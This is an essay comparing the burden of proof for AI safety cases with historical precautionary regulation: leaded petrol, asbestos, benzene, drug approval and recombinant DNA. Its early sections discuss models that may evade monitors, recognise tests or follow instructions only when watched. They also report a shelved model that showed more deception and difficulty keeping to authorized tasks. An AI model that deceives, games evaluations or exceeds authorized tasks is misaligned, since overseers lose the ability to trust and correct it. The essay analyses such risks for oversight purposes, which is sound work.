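By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a reactor design suffers core damage less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years of operation without an accident, so nuclear engineers also combine the failure rates of parts whose history they know. For example, if a power station loses outside power once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred, it should lose all power about once in 100,000 years. This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, but at Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded generators that were supposed to back one another up.

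AI developers have much less evidence to draw on, because a language model isn't built from parts with long service records, such as pumps and valves. They can measure how often a monitoring system catches bad behaviour, but a capable model might learn to avoid the monitor, so the measured rate would no longer apply.

Understanding why a model behaves as it does would help more than additional trials. Wasil and colleagues propose a test of that understanding in which developers are given a hundred models trained to behave identically on a set of tasks. Some of the models follow instructions in general, while an unknown number do so only when their inputs suggest they are being watched. The developers must tell the two kinds apart by examining the models' internal workings. If they could do this reliably for many kinds of deception, their inspection of a new model would be evidence about how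 it behaves outside tests. Wasil and colleagues thought in 2024 that research on model internals was not yet good enough to strengthen a safety case much.

### What Anthropic has shown

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a full safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company had met a specific standard set in advance. Without such a standard, a report of this kind can't be used to decide whether a model passes.

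Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured like the hacking example above. Its part on *misalignment*, meaning AI behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, makes eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. On its own, each argument makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

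Combining such arguments can support a much stronger conclusion, as long as they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the initial probability of severe misalignment is 20 per cent. A well-behaved model would certainly produce each of the four reassuring results, while a misaligned one would have a one-in-three chance of producing each. If the results are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to 0.3 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned model can reliably produce all four, perhaps because it recognizes tests, the probability falls only to 2.7 per cent. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

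METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that, as a best guess, the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

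In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an inability argument but not a trustworthiness argument. This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it will stop being reassuring as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

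Inability arguments are already becoming harder to support. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the models did so well on the relevant tests that the results no longer showed the limits of their abilities. The claim about those limits therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate.

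In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. However, METR thought those models might already have passed the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

METR had much more access for this second review, but readers can't check most of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The company said the information could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason not to publish the evidence, since evidence that helps the public judge a model could also help a competitor build a more dangerous one. But it is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator, who could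 read it in confidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Good results on behavioural tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. If she is right, a regulator that demanded safety cases today would have no reliable way to assess them.

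It is also unclear what happens if Anthropic fails to make its case, and a burden of proof has little effect if the company can carry on after failing to meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports criticism of the company for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

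### OpenAI's safety cases and the model it shelved

Such a burden can have an effect even when a company imposes it on itself. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as intended. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks.

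OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So the company's standards stopped one model without stopping development, contrary to what the critics' objection implies. But OpenAI chose the standards, ran the tests and judged the results, and it never had to show that the risk was below a stated figure. A regulator that required such proof might have had to refuse both models.

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

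By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now takes place without live internet access, the company's strongest models keep testing whether the containment holds, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI could test that response time in an afternoon, but it will find it much harder to show that someone would notice in time that the order was needed.

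OpenAI also wants other companies to follow common rules, because a company that holds back alone may fall behind its competitors. According to the December summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed level of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the level that would trigger this check or what a company would have to do to pass it.

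### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, openly makes a ban the default. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the signatories included Bengio and fellow AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at almost every mental task. The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

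The first condition sets a standard of proof based on agreement among scientists rather than a numerical limit. Scientists could consider every kind of evidence, and a few dissenters could not block a consensus. But the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reasonable disagreement about the danger as a reason not to restrict AI, whereas under the statement the same disagreement would keep the restriction in place.

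The second condition, public support, concerns who is entitled to accept the risk. A company would need the public's agreement even if it had convinced every scientist that its system was safe. Hansson's question about whether it is fair to expose people to a danger applies here, because nobody could opt out of living alongside a superintelligence. Public support is not evidence of safety, since voters might accept a dangerous system or refuse a harmless one.

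Whether scientists could ever reach a consensus depends on how much they can learn without building the prohibited system. The ban would still let them study weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues expect methods that control weaker systems to work on stronger ones too, in which case scientists could gather the necessary evidence during the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with weaker systems is little evidence of what will work on stronger ones. If they are right, that research would not be enough, and the ban might never end.

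## What past false alarms and ignored warnings show

A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a very harmful false alarm if the technology were safe enough, but if it were not, ignoring the warnings would mean missing a real danger. People who want early restrictions cite asbestos and leaded petrol, while their opponents cite saccharin, nuclear power and medicines that reached patients years late. If one kind of mistake had been far more common or more harmful in the past, that would be a reason to place the burden of proof where it makes that mistake less likely.

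### Counting the two errors

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, jagged particles and injured people who breathed it. A hundred years later, the British government decided to ban white asbestos. By then, past exposure was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

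All 14 cases are missed dangers, but they cannot be used to estimate how common missed dangers are, because the editors chose hazards whose harm was already well known. The editors also invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms and learned of an American book with about 25 examples, but the people who recommended the book declined to put forward its strongest half-dozen cases.

Hansen and Tickner searched more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation, most of them from a few publications. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence had given "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent on their scale) that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. The 88 cases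 break down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

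Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent warranted precautions. But their method puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, because an undecided case doesn't count as one. If all 32 undecided cases involved regulation and turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Someone who treated every restriction as a false alarm until the danger was confirmed would start from 36. The study therefore can't settle where the burden of proof should lie, because Hansen and Tickner had to assign it before they could count false alarms.

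Hansen and Tickner list the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries as undecided, while the sociologist Allan Mazur considers it false. According to Resources' review of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 with decades of hindsight. He found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of Hansen and Tickner's cases. But Mazur counted warnings, whether or not a government acted on them, while Hansen and Tickner counted accusations of over-regulation, so neither figure measures the share of all precautionary restrictions that were unnecessary.

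Mazur also found that a warning was more likely to be valid if it came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than if it came from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of publicity made no difference.

Other critics object to the 28 risks classified as real in the study. Responding to an earlier version, Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. He says they also took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Researchers using criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

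A commentary by the Scientific Alliance on the Cambridge Network website objects to Hansen and Tickner's rule that a case counts only if a government acted. It wrongly claims that their study treats the danger of the MMR vaccine as an open question. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link with autism, and they exclude the case only because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out some of the harm that false alarms do, such as the fall in vaccinations among British children that the scare caused.

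A more serious limitation is that the study covers only whether a danger existed, not whether the restriction was worth its cost. A rule that costs $10 billion and prevents $1 billion of damage addresses a real risk, so it can't be a false alarm by the study's definition. The Scientific Alliance suggests the example of householders having to treat old ceiling coatings containing very little asbestos as if they were hazardous.

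### False alarms that were reasonable decisions

In two of the four genuine false alarms, the government's response did not restrict anything. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

The flu campaign began after 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one of them fatally, with a strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Scientists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

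This may still have been a reasonable decision. The 1968 flu epidemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 per cent, leaving aside the vaccine's side effects. One government adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks. The advisers disagreed about the chance of a timely warning, and whether a government should wait before restricting a technology also depends on that chance.

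The other two cases did involve restrictions. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977, after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't affect people in the same way. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria. Hansen and Tickner argue that the delay did consumers little harm because good hygiene could achieve much the same result, though the US government has estimated that the benefits of irradiation are more than twice its costs.

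### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Among workers who fell ill from the additive at a New Jersey refinery, 80 per cent had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

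Manufacturers paused production, and the government held a hearing and appointed a committee of scientists. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but warned of dangers that might appear after longer use and asked for public money to continue the research. Production resumed. Herbert Needleman and David Gee write in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume that almost nobody independent of the industry studied the question for several decades. The industry maintained that the amount of lead in people's bodies was normal, but in the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that it was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

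Lead emissions from petrol were highest in the mid-1970s, when the United States and Europe each produced roughly 200,000 tonnes a year. Governments began phasing out leaded petrol that decade, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports a United Nations estimate that ending its use prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Even many false alarms like the one over saccharin would not cause nearly as much harm.

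Restricting lead in petrol would also have sacrificed little. Needleman and Gee report that an alcohol additive worked equally well and that experts considered it cleaner. When a restriction would sacrifice little, a low probability of harm is enough to justify it, so the government didn't need to be nearly certain that lead in petrol would harm the public.

A defender of the permissive standard could agree with all this, since five dead workers and centuries of medical experience are good evidence. The standard did the most damage after 1925, when the product stayed on sale and nobody outside the industry was required to find out how it affected people. Casper and colleagues want reporting and independent assessment of AI to prevent a similar gap in the evidence.

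### Deaths caused by caution

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan stopped all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less energy and more died in very cold weather. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues give the accident's toll as 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their results hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices killed more people within four years than the accident's total toll.

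This is good evidence that a precaution can kill people without anyone noticing, since death certificates don't list high electricity prices as a cause. It is weaker evidence that the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could not undo the accident. The deaths from higher prices should be compared with the deaths from accidents the shutdown might have prevented. Suppose that higher prices killed 1,362 people in four years, as many as the accident did. If a second accident would have been equally deadly, the shutdown would have had to be certain to prevent one in that time just to save as many lives as it took. If a second accident near a large city could have killed 100,000 people, preventing a 1.4 per cent chance of it would have been enough.

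The evacuation, which was also a precaution, caused most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident itself, although radiation would presumably have killed more people without it. Japan could have kept the reactors closed and helped people pay for heating.

Drug approval allows a more direct comparison, because late approvals and unsafe ones both shorten patients' lives. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to show that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, and that patients lost more from this than they saved by avoiding useless medicines. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and also occurred in other countries.

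A later change is easier to interpret. From 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged companies fees, hired more reviewers and reached its decisions sooner. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from getting drugs earlier, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe. The slower decisions had therefore done more harm than the faster ones. But the reviewers were mostly reading the same kinds of evidence more quickly, so the estimates don't show that the FDA should have accepted weaker evidence.

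Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat addressed that question in 2019 by comparing the harm from both errors. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the researchers calculated that a chance of 24 to 28 per cent would do the least harm. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the figure was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. By their estimates, the conventional standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. This is difficult to reconcile with a single rule about proof for all technologies.

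### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Nobody had shown that such bacteria would make people ill. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for the riskier experiments. They advised against doing the most dangerous ones.

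The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as evidence accumulated. In one set of tests, government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. Supporters of the permissive standard worry that precautions will block the research needed to test whether they are justified. These guidelines avoided that problem because researchers could study the feared danger in containment laboratories. The technology still became useful, as scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and patients could buy it from 1982.

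Conditions for the pause were unusually favourable. It was short and covered only some experiments, the people who proposed it were the ones who would have to stop work, and few companies yet had money at stake. AI developers, by contrast, have invested enormous sums and compete with one another, so a voluntary pause would be much harder to sustain. The episode also can't show that stricter rules would have been just as harmless.

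### Who gains from doubt, and who gains from alarm

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. A request for more research can be reasonable, but it becomes a way of delaying action when the product stays on sale and nobody has said how much research would be enough, because the company can then make the same request after every study.

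Casper and colleagues find this "deny and delay" pattern in past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and they see signs of it in the debate over AI. They invite readers to guess who made three statements, which are hard to tell apart. In one, a doctor tells Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from a 1990 paper, Fred Singer calls climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. In the third, from 2024, members of Congress say that current evidence doesn't justify the precautions in a California AI bill.

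S. J. Green led research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay before he broke with the company. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because someone who said in 1977 that the evidence against saccharin was too weak would have been right, despite sounding much like the tobacco doctor. To tell an honest request for evidence from a delaying tactic, one can ask what findings would be enough and whether the person is helping to produce them.

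Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate future dangers to draw attention away from present ones. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warnings about extinction and praising its voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the Act.

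The timing fits his explanation, but he offers no internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies, and he thinks a secret agreement unlikely. The companies' interests also differ. An investor such as Casado may gain if people think the risks are speculative, while a leading laboratory may gain if people think only experts like its own can manage them. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes both motives. If self-interest can explain whatever anyone in the industry says about AI risk, we can't use it to judge which of them is right.

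A speaker's motives affect how much we should learn from a statement. If an executive would have warned us about AI whether or not the danger was real, his warning should not change our estimate of the danger. If he was more likely to warn us if the danger was real, our estimate should rise. His motive gives us no reason to lower it in either case. Similarly, a cigarette company's denials were no evidence that smoking was safe, but it took studies of smokers to show that smoking was dangerous.

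Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it believes than its statements. OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026, is stronger evidence of sincere concern than a signature on an open letter. But sincere people can still be wrong about the danger. Neither accusation about industry motives answers the arguments of university researchers such as Bengio on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other.

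### What the record leaves out

Researchers can measure the harm a precaution does only if they have something to compare it with. Economists could compare drug approvals before and after 1992, and Japanese electricity use before and after prices rose. If every country had banned a technology before anyone used it, researchers would have no such comparison and no record of the technology's benefits. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have this effect.

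Successful precautions are also easy to mistake for false alarms. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report lists as a possible false alarm the fear that the "millennium bug" would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing software by then, so an uneventful New Year might mean either that there had never been much danger or that the repairs had removed it.

*Application of the Precautionary Principle* summarizes a study of 100 risks, which found that neither the European Union nor the United States was consistently more precautionary. Each was strict about some risks and relaxed about others, so the two don't offer a clear comparison between a cautious government and a permissive one.

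None of these histories includes a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it. People who expect humanity to survive AI sometimes point to the earlier inventions it has survived. Even if we treat a hundred inventions as independent tests, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the risk of extinction from each is probably below 3 per cent.

The evidence is weaker still because we could not be here to count unless we had survived. If a thousand worlds each developed fifty technologies, every one with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, about 605 of the worlds would survive. Historians in each of those could truthfully report that all fifty technologies proved survivable, as could historians in a thousand worlds where technology carries no such risk. Our survival therefore favours the view that we live in a safe world rather than a dangerous one by at most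 1,000 to 605.

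## How courts and regulators have assigned the burden for other technologies

Judges have to rule on bans even though historians may never agree on whether false alarms or missed dangers have done more harm. They usually start from the wording of a statute, and legislatures have assigned the burden of proof in very different ways. Some laws require the regulator to show that a product is dangerous, though not always that it has hurt anyone. Others keep the product off the market until its maker has supplied evidence.

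### Leaded petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that these words required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, but the full court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

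The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law about endangering people must allow action before anyone is hurt. They also rejected the requirement that harm be "probable", because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of a great harm can therefore justify regulation, as can a large chance of a lesser one. The threshold probability also falls as the possible loss rises, but it depends on what would be lost through the restriction as well.

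The judges explained why nobody could have produced the proof the companies wanted. Cars had been emitting lead at then-current levels for no more than 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects would take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed some of the lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also absorbed lead from food and old paint, which made the effects of car emissions hard to isolate. It would have been wrong to poison volunteers to speed up the research.

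The companies wanted the EPA to consider petrol "in and of itself". Suppose petrol and food each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a child's blood. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but symptoms of poisoning can appear at a total of 50 to 60. The D.C. Circuit compared the companies' approach to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed fourteen. The harm a technology adds can depend on dangers people already face, so any measure of its marginal risk should take those dangers into account.

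The ruling let officials draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected relationships, but they had to explain their reasoning and could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The majority also noted that another section of the Act was stricter, requiring the EPA to find that a pollutant actually harmed people before listing it for national air quality standards. The judges thought this reasonable because a listing started a long and disruptive process in which every state had to plan how to meet the standards. Bommasani and colleagues also want stronger evidence for larger commitments.

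### Benzene

Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial products. High exposures cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to lower the limit in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1, but it had very little evidence about exposures below 10. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers with low exposures, where it would have expected 0.2, but all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals.

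OSHA's general policy was to assume that if a substance caused cancer at any dose, no dose was safe unless industry proved otherwise. The agency then set the lowest limit that companies could meet without ruin. Justice Stevens wrote in the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) that the workplace safety law did not allow this. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers facing a "significant" risk. Stevens feared that OSHA could otherwise apply its policy to thousands of substances, at enormous cost and for little benefit.

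Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk from benzene at 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not". The agency did not have to show that exposure at that level would probably kill people, because even a small chance of death can be a significant risk. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour might well be significant, but that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water could not be. OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty", and it could lean towards caution in interpreting the data if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

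OSHA might have won under that test. An industry witness had estimated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one in 2,000 workers. This is half the one-in-1,000 risk that Stevens said might be significant, and 500,000 times the one-in-a-billion risk that he said could not be. But OSHA had refused to rely on the estimate and offered no other, so the Court had no finding of significant risk to uphold.

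Justice Marshall and three other dissenters thought the ruling put "the burden of medical uncertainty" on workers. If scientists couldn't yet measure a risk, OSHA might never be able to call it significant, and people would go on breathing the chemical. Stevens answered that OSHA could order air monitoring and medical tests where exposure was below the limit, which would protect the most sensitive workers and show whether the limit was too high. Casper and colleagues make a similar case for process rules, though monitoring helps only if doctors can detect the damage while it is still treatable.

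Marshall's worry was plausible. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the government later applied the test to dust in cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects and that mills should monitor their workers' health, but in 1985 the government found too little evidence that lower exposure limits would reduce a significant risk.

Only two other justices joined the passage on the burden of proof, so it lacked a majority. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA had failed to prove its case, and according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, he would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a dispute over cotton dust. It decided that the law did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits, because Congress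 had already done so when it told OSHA to protect workers as far as was feasible.

Although the benzene and petrol rulings had different results, both allowed regulators to act on a significant risk without proof of harm. The EPA had studied lead and concluded that the risk was significant, while OSHA had presumed that benzene was dangerous at any level and left industry to disprove it. In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 part per million, this time with estimates of the risk.

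### Asbestos

The EPA spent ten years on asbestos and reviewed more than a hundred studies before announcing in 1989 that it would ban almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how they were counted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. But a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to address an unreasonable risk with "the least burdensome requirements" that would be adequate. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Smith concluded that the agency therefore carried a heavier burden for a ban than for a milder rule. To justify a ban, it had to show that warning labels, workplace controls and the other measures listed in the Act would not be enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with no new rules, without calculating what anything in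 between would achieve.

Judge Smith also objected to the cost of some parts of the ban. The EPA's figures work out at an average of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved across all the products, but the cost differed greatly from one product to another.

| Product | Lives the EPA expected to save | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
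| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The EPA had counted only the lives the ban would save over 13 years. A worker who was 20 at the time would still have been at risk more than thirty years after that period ended, so the ban's benefits were larger than the agency estimated. The EPA called these later lives "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend even the most expensive parts of the ban. The judges accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could justify any cost. An agency that can estimate a benefit should do so, because otherwise nobody can check whether the benefit is large enough.

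The EPA had a much stronger case for banning asbestos in brakes and similar products. This part of the ban accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths the agency expected to prevent, at a comparatively low cost per life. But a study the EPA had commissioned warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos ones, and the agency had not estimated how many people might die in the resulting crashes. It had also declined to assess the cancer risk from substitutes for asbestos pipe, some of which contained known carcinogens. The court wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a substitute causes it. Steel's consistency test likewise requires that precautionary rules be judged by the harm they may cause as well as the harm they prevent.

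The duty to consider milder measures is harder to assess. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to consider them, and comparing each measure with the next is also the right way to balance costs. But a regulator that must rule out every milder measure for every product may never finish. With six milder measures and ten kinds of product, it would need sixty assessments before its first ban, and a company could challenge any of them in court. Even a modest standard of proof for each assessment may therefore make the ban as a whole very hard to justify.

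Some of the ban survived, because the court let the EPA prohibit new uses of asbestos and products that companies no longer made. But the ruling badly weakened the chemicals law as a whole, and according to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the law a dead letter. The EPA had failed to fully ban one of the world's best-known carcinogens, and for many years it did not try to use the same powers to ban another chemical.

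### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome." The EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which the old law had made part of that decision. It still takes costs into account when it chooses what to do about the risk. Congress also required the EPA to reach a decision about a new chemical's risk before a company can start production. Previously, a company could generally start if the EPA did not object within 90 days.

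The EPA used its new powers to ban retail sales to consumers of paint strippers containing methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed people. Manufacturers sued because they thought the ban went too far, and environmental groups sued because it left out commercial users. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that banning retail sales was a reasonable way to remove the risk to consumers. Under the old wording, the EPA would first have had to show that a warning label or another milder measure would not be enough. In 2024 the agency banned white asbestos, 35 years after its first attempt.

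The EPA bore the burden of proof for restricting an existing chemical throughout, but the amount it had to show changed, and that determined whether it could use the law.

### Uncertain and hypothetical risks in Europe

In December 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists knew that bacteria in animals could become resistant to it, and doctors used closely related drugs to treat people. Nobody had shown how often resistant bacteria passed from animals to humans, or that anyone had fallen ill as a result. Pfizer, the only producer, asked the EU's Court of First Instance (now called the General Court) to annul the ban.

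Pfizer also asked for the ban to be suspended during the case. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused, reasoning that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. Virginiamycin therefore stayed off the market for the three years before the judgment. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, too, the rule for what happened during the dispute was separate from the rule for who bore the burden of proof.

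The judgment of September 2002 distinguished an uncertain risk from a purely hypothetical one. *Precautionary Principle*, a survey of the court's case law, quotes the main passages. The EU did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real or of how serious its effects would be, but it could not rely on "mere conjecture" that had not been scientifically verified. Before taking precautions, it had to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be.

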